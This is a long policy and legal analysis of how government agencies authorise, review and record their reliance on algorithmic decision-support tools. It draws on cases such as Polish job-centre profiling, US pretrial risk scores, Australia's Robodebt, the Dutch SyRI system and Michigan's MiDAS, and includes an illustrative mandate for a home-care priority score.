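Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a simple rule-based algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that the system was formally decision support because it advised the caseworkers who dealt with each jobseeker. According to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, 2 per cent of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in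 the second and 33 per cent in the third. People in the third profile had the least chance of assistance, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reported that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed there.

Caseworkers rarely changed the profile, although they had good reasons to doubt it. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the profile's designers had misconceived its main variable and had fitted the formula to their own assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. In the government's own evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch cites, 44 per cent of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

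Automation bias cannot easily explain why people would leave a tool's results in place while calling the tool useless. HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. Money was also short. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received training, subsidised work or similar help, so a caseworker who moved someone to a better profile often had little to offer them.

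*How Context Matters*, a study of the same Polish system, identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on whether frontline staff can oversee an algorithm. Earlier research had focused on the limits of people's attention and reasoning. The Polish case suggests that even sceptical, observant staff might make almost no corrections.

A formal hurdle does not always discourage officials from overriding a system. Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline mandatory investigations, and they still declined about a third of them. Their supervisors evidently approved, whereas Polish caseworkers faced rules designed to keep the category fixed. The Polish profiling ended because the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that it violated data protection standards, and a new government then withdrew it.

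### Overrides that may make decisions worse

American judges often depart from algorithmic advice. Courts in several places introduced risk scores to help judges decide which defendants to release before trial, and reformers expected fewer people to go to jail. Green cites studies in which judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Research by Alex Albright, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. Judges in whiter counties were also more likely to follow the scores, which widened the racial gap.

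Green treats these overrides as harmful, but a higher detention rate does not by itself show that the judges were mistaken. A judge may know about a threat to a witness that the score leaves out. Once the defendant is in jail, nobody can observe whether he would have committed a crime or missed his hearing if released. The racial differences are harder to defend, although two people with the same score can have different cases.

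These problems would remain without the tool, because officials are inconsistent on their own. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, note that criminal sentences vary with the defendant's race and that decisions on disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. Officials get tired, forget things and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. They argue that an agency should ask whether a tool does better than people at a specific task, rather than whether it is perfect.

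By one estimate, a machine-learning algorithm could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent with no increase in crime. That estimate is for a system in which the algorithm's predictions determine who is jailed. If judges keep overriding the algorithm, the benefit would be smaller, and there might be none. An agency therefore has to compare officials alone, the tool alone, and officials using the tool. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals earned no more with a tool than without one, even though the tool alone would have done better than most of them.

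### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose the home-care tool sorts 1,000 applicants into urgent and non-urgent queues and puts 100 of them (10 per cent) in the wrong one. A caseworker who checks the results can correct some of those 100 errors, but she can also move some of the other 900 applicants to the wrong queue. Four caseworkers might get the following results.

| Caseworker | Wrong results corrected | Right results overturned | Errors left |
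|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 |
| Hurried | 20 of 100 | 9 of 900 (1%) | 80 + 9 = 89 |
| Careful | 60 of 100 | 18 of 900 (2%) | 40 + 18 = 58 |
| Overconfident | 40 of 100 | 72 of 900 (8%) | 60 + 72 = 132 |

The overconfident caseworker catches twice as many of the tool's errors as the hurried one, but the department would do better without her review. Right results outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a small rate of mistaken overrides adds many errors. If *c* is the share of wrong results she corrects and *w* is the share of right results she overturns, review reduces the total only when:

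100*c* > 900*w*, or *c* > 9*w*

Review is less likely to reduce the total number of errors when the tool is more accurate. If the supplier improves the tool so that it gets only 2 per cent of cases wrong, it makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. The careful caseworker, with the same habits as before, still corrects 60 per cent of these, or 12, but she also overturns about 20 of the 980 right results. That leaves about 28 errors, which is more than the tool made alone.

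The official's attention might also decline. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied how people use algorithmic recommendations in recruitment and found that overseers have more reason to leave the work to a tool as its quality improves. He concluded that people and AI together may sometimes perform best with a lower-quality AI. An agency would rarely want to buy a worse tool for this reason, but when it upgrades a system, it should not assume that staff who caught the old version's mistakes will also catch the new version's.

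Counting errors treats them all as equally serious, which they may not be. Suppose the tool's 100 errors are all urgent applicants in the slow queue, and leaving one of them there does twice as much harm as moving up someone who could have waited. Without review, the harm is 200 units. The overconfident caseworker leaves 60 urgent people in the slow queue and moves up 72 who could have waited, for a total of 192. Her review now helps slightly, although it still increases the number of errors. (If the people she moves up delay others who need care urgently, the harm is larger.)

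The department cannot tell from the override rate whether a caseworker's review is catching the system's errors. The careful caseworker changes 78 results, 60 of them correctly (77 per cent). The overconfident one changes 112, 40 of them correctly (36 per cent). A manager who saw only their override rates, 8 and 11 per cent, might reasonably think that both were reviewing conscientiously, or even that the second was more independent.

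### Replies to Green

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that staff make better decisions with it and that any human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

The Allegheny findings count against Green's more sweeping statements about what reviewers can do. He acknowledges them but also cites research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. Both sets of findings can be true, because the Allegheny staff had independent information about each family, which other reviewers often lack. His general conclusion also relies heavily on experiments in which people make predictions about strangers from a short list of facts, and so have little to add.

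Review can also serve purposes other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy. An applicant can tell a caseworker that her daughter has stopped visiting, and the caseworker can ask what happened. The applicant may value this conversation even if the error rate stays the same. A caseworker who never speaks to her and has one minute for her file can't offer it, so an agency that defends review for this reason has to make sure caseworkers talk with applicants.

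Public approval would have weaknesses too. An agency writes its own justification, as it writes its own impact assessment, and members of the public may be no better than caseworkers at spotting a badly weighted score. Also, many statutes require a person to exercise the discretion, so an agency often cannot drop the official even if her review adds errors. The more practical lesson from Green's work is that the person who approves the tool should not accept a known weakness on the ground that caseworkers will correct it, unless somebody has measured whether they do.

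### Reviewing text from language models

These studies tested scores, grades and short recommendations. Officials now also receive summaries and draft reasons from language models, but there is little experimental evidence on how well public servants review them. A recent hiring experiment at the University of Washington is fairly close to such a test. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and that four of the five were equally qualified. Participants chose first without a recommendation, and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones. Their choices tended to reflect the bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations to control how biased they were, basing them on their earlier study of three common AI systems.

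This agrees with the Joint Research Centre's results and gives no reason to think that newer tools make reviewers more resistant to bias. Two other findings may need to change, in opposite directions. Errors may be easier to catch, because a draft decision, unlike a score of 62, contains dates, quotations and reasons that an official can check against the file. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* pointed out that millions of people had easily spotted factual errors in ChatGPT. But newer models make fewer obvious errors, so reviewers have less reason to stay alert.

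Summaries may also weaken review. The Allegheny staff caught errors because they looked at the records themselves. A caseworker who reads only a model's summary has nothing to compare it with, so she could miss an omission even if she is attentive, experienced and free to disagree.

### Which designs have evidence behind them?

Evidence from real decisions best supports giving officials their own view of the case and enough time to use it. The Allegheny study did not isolate the effect of time, but earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely too much on decision support when tasks are complex and time is short. These findings don't establish how many minutes a home-care file needs, so the department would have to try different caseloads and see when caseworkers start missing things.

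Some experimental evidence supports asking officials to make a preliminary decision before they see the output. Green describes this as one of the more promising ways to improve how people work with algorithms. It prevents the score from determining what the caseworker looks for in the file. However, the Dutch police officers followed advice that confirmed what they already thought, so a caseworker who has committed herself to a wrong answer may be slower to accept a correct score. Making a preliminary decision also takes longer, so a department might reserve it for refusals and a random sample of other cases.

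Giving officials feedback on their decisions is a popular idea, but there is less evidence that it works. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the tool's were correct. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Practice alone does not seem to be enough. The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when they were told how the algorithm worked. Welfare officials also rarely find out what happened to the people they refused. Useful feedback would therefore have to come from a colleague who decides a sample of the same files without seeing the score or the first decision.

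Monitoring overrides can reveal patterns that are not visible in any single file, such as the racial differences in Kentucky judges' overrides. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides both to detect officials' biases and to improve the AI. Some evidence also suggests that people rely less blindly on automation when they expect to answer for their decisions. But if an agency examines only overrides, staff are safer agreeing with the system, so the agency should also examine a sample of agreements. Green notes that nobody has properly evaluated rules requiring written reasons or a supervisor's approval.

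Many policies require explanations and training, but the evidence that these help officials catch errors is weaker than one might expect. In several studies that Green reviews, explanations failed to improve decisions or made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Caseworkers still need training to know what a score means, but completing it is poor evidence that they will notice a wrong score.

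The department can test its own reviewers fairly cheaply. It could take 500 closed files on which experienced nurses agree about the urgency, attach wrong scores to 50 and right scores to 450, and mix them into caseworkers' normal work without sending any letters. If the caseworkers corrected 30 of the wrong scores and overturned 9 of the right ones, their rates would be 60 and 2 per cent, the same as those of the careful caseworker in the table. With only 50 wrong scores, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 46 and 74 per cent, but even 46 per cent is well above the 18 per cent below which review of this tool would do more harm than good.

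## How are the authority to rely and the reliance itself recorded?

Suppose the home-care department refuses a woman's application and she challenges the refusal in court two years later. By then the caseworker has left and the supplier has replaced the AI tool. The court would want two kinds of record. A standing record shows that the department had authorised the tool, and for which decisions and on what conditions. A case record shows how the caseworker used it on this application.

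An agency can record the authority to rely on an AI tool without recording the reliance itself, or the reverse. A court can't learn from a published approval whether a caseworker read the medical reports, or from a detailed log of her work whether anyone had allowed her to use the tool.

### Finland's deployment decision

Finland has one of the clearest forms of standing record. Since 1 May 2023, a public authority there must make a formal deployment decision before it starts to automate decisions. The rules come from an amendment to the country's law on public information management, which appears in the state's legal database as Finlex's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023). A deployment decision must contain at least:

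- the reasons for it, including the conditions for deployment and the legal provisions applied
- a list of the documents it rests on
- the date of the decision and the planned start date
- who made the decision
- a contact for questions about the system.

The authority must publish the current decision on its website and keep it for at least five years after the year in which it retires the system. If a change requires the authority to reassess the conditions for deployment, it must make a new decision. Authorities that were already automating had 18 months to make one if they wanted to continue.

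The authority must also document its processing rules clearly enough to demonstrate that they are lawful. The documents must show how it prevents discrimination, investigates the facts, hears the person concerned and gives reasons. Each document names the person who approved it, who must check that its contents are lawful.

The KEHA Centre, a state agency that supports Finland's employment services, made one of these decisions in October 2024 and published it as *Automated decision-making* (2024). The decision allowed rule-based software to issue statements about jobseekers for use by the bodies that pay unemployment benefit. It explains at length why the law permits this, and names the head of unit who presented it and the director who approved it. It includes much less about how well the software works; the Centre states that it tested the procedure thoroughly but gives no error rate.

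Finnish law also connects the standing record to individual cases. When software decides a case, the authority must tell the person concerned and say where to find the deployment decision. For at least five years afterwards, the authority must be able to show which processing rules it used to decide the case and at which stages a human took part.

However, none of this would apply to the home-care score, because a decision counts as automated only if no person reviews and approves it. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, also uses software to draft decisions that an officer checks and finalises, and it does not treat these as automated. An official might therefore merely sign a draft without the law requiring the careful records it requires for automated decisions. An agency could still voluntarily use the same form for decision support, since the five items would fit on a page.

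### Registers and published assessments

Other governments mostly publish descriptions of their systems rather than the decisions that authorised them.

| Record | Latest count | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's impact assessments | 32 | Canada's AI register lists 409 systems |
| UK transparency records | 133 | No central tally of tools to compare with |
| Dutch algorithm register | 1,507 | Outsiders struggle to use the entries |
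| EU database of high-risk systems | No count yet | The EU has postponed the high-risk rules |

In Canada, departments publish the results of the impact assessment that determines who must approve a system. The number of published assessments is growing slowly. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 in August 2024, and Mabkhout later found 32.

Canada's AI register, launched in November 2025, is broader but has less detail about each system. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86 per cent of the 409 systems were for internal use, which partly explains why so few have an impact assessment. The entries describe what a system can do and who developed it, but obscure the discretion and training of the people who use it. An applicant could learn from an entry that a tool exists, but probably not whether her caseworker was free to disagree with it.

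The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that departments had published 125 records by the time it appeared, including one for every tool they had identified as in scope by March 2025. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) counted 133 a few months later.

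The British standard is government policy rather than law. A minister said in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) that a team requesting money for a tool within the standard's scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This should work well for large purchases but would probably miss a tool that needs no new budget, such as a feature a supplier adds to software the department already owns. The minister also said that no single mandatory reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in use, so nobody can say what proportion the 133 records cover.

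The Dutch register is much larger, and some of its entries are fairly detailed. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs et al., 2026) examines a Dutch city's entry for Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The entry covers the data, the articles of law that the tool applies, the caseworkers' discretion, the complaints procedure and the fact that the city has carried out impact assessments. The researchers then mapped the system with eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups. They identified hazards they could not have found from the register alone, including a gradual decline in the tool's performance and people being unable to contest wrong decisions. The group was small, but Rotterdam's auditors had similar doubts about their city's register and concluded that it was unclear whom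 it was meant to inform.

Article 49 of the EU's AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of most kinds of high-risk system in an EU database before they start using it. Each entry will include a summary of the authority's fundamental-rights assessment. Entries about policing, migration and border control will go into a section that the public cannot see. The duty depends on the high-risk rules, which now start in December 2027.

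Das and Guha compared the information that registers around the world collect. All of the registers name the system and the organisation responsible, but only the French and Dutch ones have a field for the legal basis. By their count, only the American inventory has a field for appeals, but the British template has a section on appeals, so the comparison may understate what a full British record contains. The American inventory covers 21 of the 23 subjects they looked for, but on average agencies had filled in only 55 per cent of the available fields.

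The missing legal basis matters most, because without it a reader cannot tell what power the official is exercising. A register entry also does not authorise anything. If the home-care department listed its tool without approving it, the entry would make the mistake public without correcting it.

Registers can still help agencies control their own systems, even if no member of the public reads them. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research that found filling in entries has a "disciplinary effect", because an agency has to find out what it is using and who is responsible.

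### What 23 Australian agencies disclosed

In October 2025, Australia's information commissioner looked for agencies that parliament had authorised to automate decisions, rather than starting with known systems, and checked whether their websites disclosed that they did so. The review, published in January 2026, found 64 statutes that authorise automated decisions, compared with the 46 that the Attorney-General's Department had counted in 2024. Parliament may have added some in between, but the difference also suggests that these powers are hard to track.

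The 23 agencies fell into three groups:

- Four (17 per cent) disclosed that they used automated decision-making.
- Nine (39 per cent) mentioned it without confirming that they used it.
- Ten (43 per cent) did not mention it.

None of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions. The four that disclosed their use were unclear about how it worked in practice.

These figures do not establish whether the 19 agencies were hiding anything, because an agency may have the authority to automate and never use it, and the commissioner's office did not ask the agencies what they were doing. The office found no outside evidence of automation at nine of the ten silent agencies. One regulator, though, had published a statement that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may well have been true, since a fee calculator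 need not be AI, but a reader could easily conclude from it that people made all the decisions.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing was one of the four agencies that disclosed their use of automation. Its website named the person who authorises automation and gave brief examples. But in October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the public could not tell how an assessor's entries produced a home-care result. An agency that discloses that it automates decisions has therefore done only a small part of explaining them.

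Australia's Freedom of Information Act protects people from being disadvantaged by an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. Suppose the home-care tool follows an unpublished rule that treats a blank answer about falls as "no falls". An applicant who left the question blank because her doctor's letter already covered it could argue that the department may not hold the blank against her.

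The commissioner recommended that agencies publish whether they automate decisions, which decisions are involved, the statute that authorises the automation and the policies they follow. In its submission on the new guidelines, *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's Consultation on Part 13* (2026), the Attorney-General's Department warned that publishing algorithms or technical details might raise concerns about intellectual property, national security or fraud. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the rules that select people for fraud checks, for example, but not a good reason to withhold the legal power, the approver's position or whether officials may override the result.

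### The privacy-policy duty from 10 December 2026

Australian agencies will soon have a more specific duty to disclose. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a consultation paper, sets out three conditions for it to apply:

1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
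2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

Decision support meets the first condition if it is a key factor in the official's decision and is directly connected to it. The paper's example is a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. The duty applies if the score is a key factor in deciding whose call to attend to first, but it would not apply to a spreadsheet that only calculates callers' ages from their dates of birth. The home-care score is much closer to the first spreadsheet.

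The department must then state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information the program uses, what kinds of decisions the program makes alone, and what kinds it helps people make. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the duty covers every decision made after it takes effect, even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

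One sentence might be enough for the home-care tool: "We use information about your health, living conditions and family to calculate a priority score, which our caseworkers use when deciding on home care." This would be useful, but it leaves out the legal power, the approver and whether caseworkers may depart from the score. The duty also does not require the department to tell an applicant that it used the tool in her case, and it gives her no right to contest the result. Western Australia's own law has gone further since July 2026, requiring organisations it covers to notify people about significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use the automation, and let people ask for human intervention.

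### When does an AI output become a federal record?

These are all standing records. The most detailed recent guidance on case records is the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Fischer (2026), the acting chief records officer, sent to agencies on 21 August 2026.

Using an AI system does not in itself create a federal record. Information becomes one if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business, and if the agency preserves it, or ought to, as evidence of its activities or for the information it contains. To decide whether AI material qualifies, agencies should consider whether they:

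- used it in official business
- relied on it in making a decision
- circulated it to others
- integrated it into their own systems
- controlled it
- need it for business or legal reasons.

Suppose an American caseworker asks a language model to summarise 40 pages of medical reports. If she finds the summary useless and closes it, the summary is probably not a record, because nobody acted on it. A search history she keeps only to refresh her memory is probably a personal file. If she saves the summary in the department's system and uses it to decide the application, it is probably a record.

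An AI summary is hard to classify if a caseworker reads it in the supplier's browser window, refuses care because of it and saves nothing. Her reliance suggests that it is a record. But the National Archives also advises that an agency does not necessarily "receive" material that is only on an outside company's platform, and its examples of outputs that are likely to be records are ones an agency has captured and saved. Each agency is mainly responsible for deciding whether such an output is a record. A department that wants to avoid the problem should save these outputs automatically, so that caseworkers don't have to remember to do it.

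An agency may keep an audit trail of everything its employees do in an AI system, but keeping the trail in that system does not make it a federal record. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures part of it to investigate an employee. The log of an ordinary refusal may therefore be unprotected until someone complains, and by then the agency may have deleted it.

### Destroying intermediary records

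Even when an output is a federal record, the agency may not have to keep it for long. The agency can destroy a "transitory" record when the record is no longer needed, provided that it is needed for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations. The National Archives advises that agencies can destroy an "intermediary" record, which is used to create a later record, once the later record exists.

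If the caseworker uses the summary to write her decision letter, the summary looks like an intermediary record. On a quick reading of the memorandum, the department could delete it as soon as she finished the letter. Relying on the summary to write the letter would then be a reason both to treat it as a record and to allow its destruction.

General Records Schedule 5.2, the rule that authorises the destruction, excludes records that an agency needs as evidence of decision-making. That exclusion should cover a summary that led a caseworker to refuse care. But the memorandum's short definition of an intermediary record omits the exclusion, so an official who read only the memorandum could delete the evidence in good faith. The National Archives could correct this by adding a sentence and an example about a decision on someone's benefits.

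### Could a court reconstruct what happened?

The table shows how far the American guidance would help the court answer its questions about the woman's challenge, and compares the guidance with Finland's rules for fully automated decisions.

| The court's question | United States | Finland, automated decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tool produce? | In the file if the department saved it and did not treat it as intermediary | The decision itself |
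| Which version or rules produced it? | Commercial software is probably not a record | The authority must be able to show this for five years |
| Which documents did the official read? | Only in a log, which may not be a record | The authority must show the stages at which a person took part |
| Would the official have decided differently without the tool? | No record required | Does not arise if no official decided |

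An American court would probably receive the application, the decision and the reasons in the letter. It could judge from these whether the reasons were adequate, but it could not reliably tell whether the caseworker had formed her own view or copied the tool's, because a language model can draft a letter with good reasons in either case.

The court would also find it hard to question her. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), American courts have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision, and normally judge the decision on the agency's record. That rule makes sense when the record shows what the official considered, but less so if she read only a summary that was later deleted. The agency's duty to preserve evidence usually begins once it can foresee a lawsuit, which may be long after a routine deletion.

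If a department treats a supplier's commercial model as a non-record, the Federal Records Act does not require it to keep the version that produced a score, so it may be unable to repeat the result. Canada addresses this partly by requiring departments to secure access to released versions in their contracts. An easier precaution is to save the version number, the input data and the score with each case. These records would not let the department rerun the old model, but an expert could use them to check whether the data were right and how the same version had scored similar applicants.

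A department that saves everything will have logs that contain health information and track its staff. If managers rank caseworkers by reading time, some will open a document and leave it on the screen while they do something else. The department should therefore use the logs only for appeals, audits and investigations of serious complaints. A log can show that a caseworker opened the medical report, but not that she thought about it. A short note she made before seeing the score would be better evidence of her own judgement.

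### A specimen mandate for the home-care tool

The mandate below is the author's illustration. Its Act, dates and limits are invented, and it applies to a hypothetical machine-learning tool that scores applicants' priority from 0 to 100.

**Mandate HC-1: use of the home-care priority score (author's illustration)**

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Legal power | Under section 12 of the Home Care Act, the department head "may" approve care for people who need help to live safely at home. Caseworkers decide under her written delegation of 1 March 2027. The tool has no power to decide. |
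| Approver | The department head, after reading the legal advice, the test results and the independent reviewer's comments. The programme manager may not approve or renew this mandate. |
| Permitted decisions | Caseworkers may use the score to choose which application to open first and as one consideration in deciding how soon care begins. Nobody may use it to refuse care, set hours of care or select people for fraud checks. |
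| Users | Caseworkers who hold a current delegation and have completed training on this tool. |
| Override rule | A caseworker may depart from any score without permission, and gives a reason in one sentence. Each month, a colleague who cannot see the scores decides a random sample of the same files again, including files where the caseworker agreed with the score. |
| Conditions | The department tells every applicant about the score. A nurse reviews the priority of anyone who has waited 30 days. This mandate covers version 3 only, so a retrained model needs a new one. |
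| Case record | Mandate number, software version, input data, score, documents opened and when, the caseworker's view before seeing the score, her decision and her reasons. The department keeps these for five years or until any appeal ends, whichever is later. |
| Expiry | 31 March 2028. If nobody renews the mandate, the software stops showing scores. |
| Stopping trigger | A nurse finds more than 10 urgent cases in the monthly sample of 200 files from the slow queue. The operations manager turns off the scores that day, and caseworkers sort applications themselves. |

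The fixed expiry date requires someone to review the tool again, but approval for a useful tool could lapse because an official was on leave. The department could reduce that risk by starting the renewal three months early. An expiry date with early renewal seems better than letting an approval continue indefinitely because nobody has reconsidered it.

The permitted uses are probably the hardest terms to enforce. A caseworker who has seen a score of 15 cannot easily ignore it when she decides whether to approve care. Hiding the score once it has been used to queue the application would be safer, but she would then have to decide without it how soon care begins.

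The mandate cannot create legal authority that the Act does not give, but stating the power at the top lets a lawyer check whether the Act grants it.

The department should publish the page and print its number on every decision letter, much as Finnish authorities direct people to their deployment decisions. Before launch, it could give a lawyer the mandate and the case records from ten trial applications, and ask her to explain how each caseworker used the score. If she can't, the department should change what it records before using the tool on real applicants.

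## What happens when officials rely on a system without authority or outside its limits?

A court can set aside a decision based on unlawful use of a system, but by then the person affected may have paid a debt they never owed or gone a month without income. Four systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan failed in different ways, and none of the failures depended on advanced AI.

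### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia ran Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The system divided a recipient's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, then compared each fortnight's share with what the recipient had reported. If the recipient couldn't explain the difference, the Department of Human Services demanded repayment.

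Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all. She then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no income. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. She would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

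Under the Social Security Act, her entitlement depended on her actual income in each fortnight, so average income alone could not establish a debt. Section 6A, which let the department automate decisions, did not change that test. The debt would also have been invalid if a clerk had calculated it by hand from the same average.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

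### Who knew about the legal doubts?

Human Services outlined the idea in June 2014 without identifying the legislation as an obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Later that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

In February 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation. Within weeks, the proposal for Cabinet stated that none was needed. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed in the same way as before. The royal commission found in 2023 that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice seemed to have reversed.

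Officials had later chances to stop the scheme. Tribunal members rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the department did not change its method. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme complied with the legislation. The royal commission later found that deception involving Social Services had led to this conclusion. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

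The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers who were helping to prepare the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Anti-Corruption Commission referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions made to its investigators would be inadmissible at a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

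### The software that kept cancelling payments

Robodebt's method was unlawful from the start. In the second Australian case, the software had matched the law until parliament changed it.

People on unemployment benefits in Australia must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. If someone repeatedly failed to do so, an official at Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decided whether they had a reasonable excuse. If they did not, the official recorded the failure and software cancelled their payment, leaving them without it for at least four weeks.

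Until April 2022, the law provided that the payment "must" be reduced or cancelled in these circumstances. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so someone also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate for the recipient. But nobody changed the software, and officials did not consider the question themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law.

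The mistake began while officials were preparing the bill. At the employment department, which was responsible for the policy, the policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on the bill as "critically important", but the department replied that it did not intend to change any processes. Both agencies then checked their work against the existing process, so the checks could not reveal that the process itself had become unlawful.

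Section 6A could not rescue these decisions either, because the software had no step for considering the person's circumstances.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but 16 per cent of people using the employment service. The total may be much larger. The Ombudsman investigated only the first cancellation power, but he notes concerns about a second. He also cites a Guardian report of an analysis that put the number of people affected by illegal cancellations at more than 300,000.

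### SyRI and the limits of a statute

Unlike the Australian agencies, the Dutch government had a statute written for its system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie). SyRI linked government records on matters such as work, tax, housing and benefits to identify people who might be committing fraud. A "risk report" meant that someone was worth investigating, but it did not itself stop a benefit.

Dutch agencies had linked records in this way for years before parliament gave SyRI its own legal basis in 2014. The statute listed the kinds of data agencies could use, how long they could keep the results and who could request a project. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) names five projects that began after the change, most of them aimed at particular neighbourhoods. The government kept a register of risk reports but did not separately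 notify the people listed in it.

Civil society groups, two individuals and a trade union federation challenged the legislation. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights also requires a fair balance between that aim and people's private lives. The court held that the legislation did not strike this balance because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

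In *Bridges*, South Wales Police lost mainly because the rules on facial recognition left officers too much choice. The Dutch rules on SyRI were much more detailed, but an outsider still could not check how the system picked people out. It would be hard to personally blame an official who relied on SyRI before February 2020, because that official could point to an Act of parliament, a ministerial decision and a formal project request, even though the system's legal basis was invalid.

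### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a rule-based system called MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records, and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual income. If the figures differed, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that former claimants no longer checked. Someone who did not reply within ten days could be found to have committed fraud without any official considering the case. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

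The state later reviewed these findings and concluded that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fully automated ones were wrong. In an earlier, partial review, the rate was 93 per cent. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 findings, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so we can't tell how much the staff helped, but their involvement did not make the findings reliable.

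Grant Bauserman and others sued, arguing that the agency had taken their property without due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to respond. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing started when the agency took the money, not when it sent a notice. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), it ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for breaches of the Michigan constitution, even though no statute provided for them. They cannot do so if the constitution leaves enforcement to the legislature or the legislature has already provided an adequate remedy. The dissenting judges thought the legislature should decide whether to create such a remedy. A court approved the state's $20 million settlement in 2024.

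### Repayment and damages

When a decision is invalid, the agency normally has to return what it took. The Australian government refunded or cancelled the debts based on averaged tax data. But a refund does not compensate someone who borrowed at high interest to pay a false debt, or who became ill from the stress.

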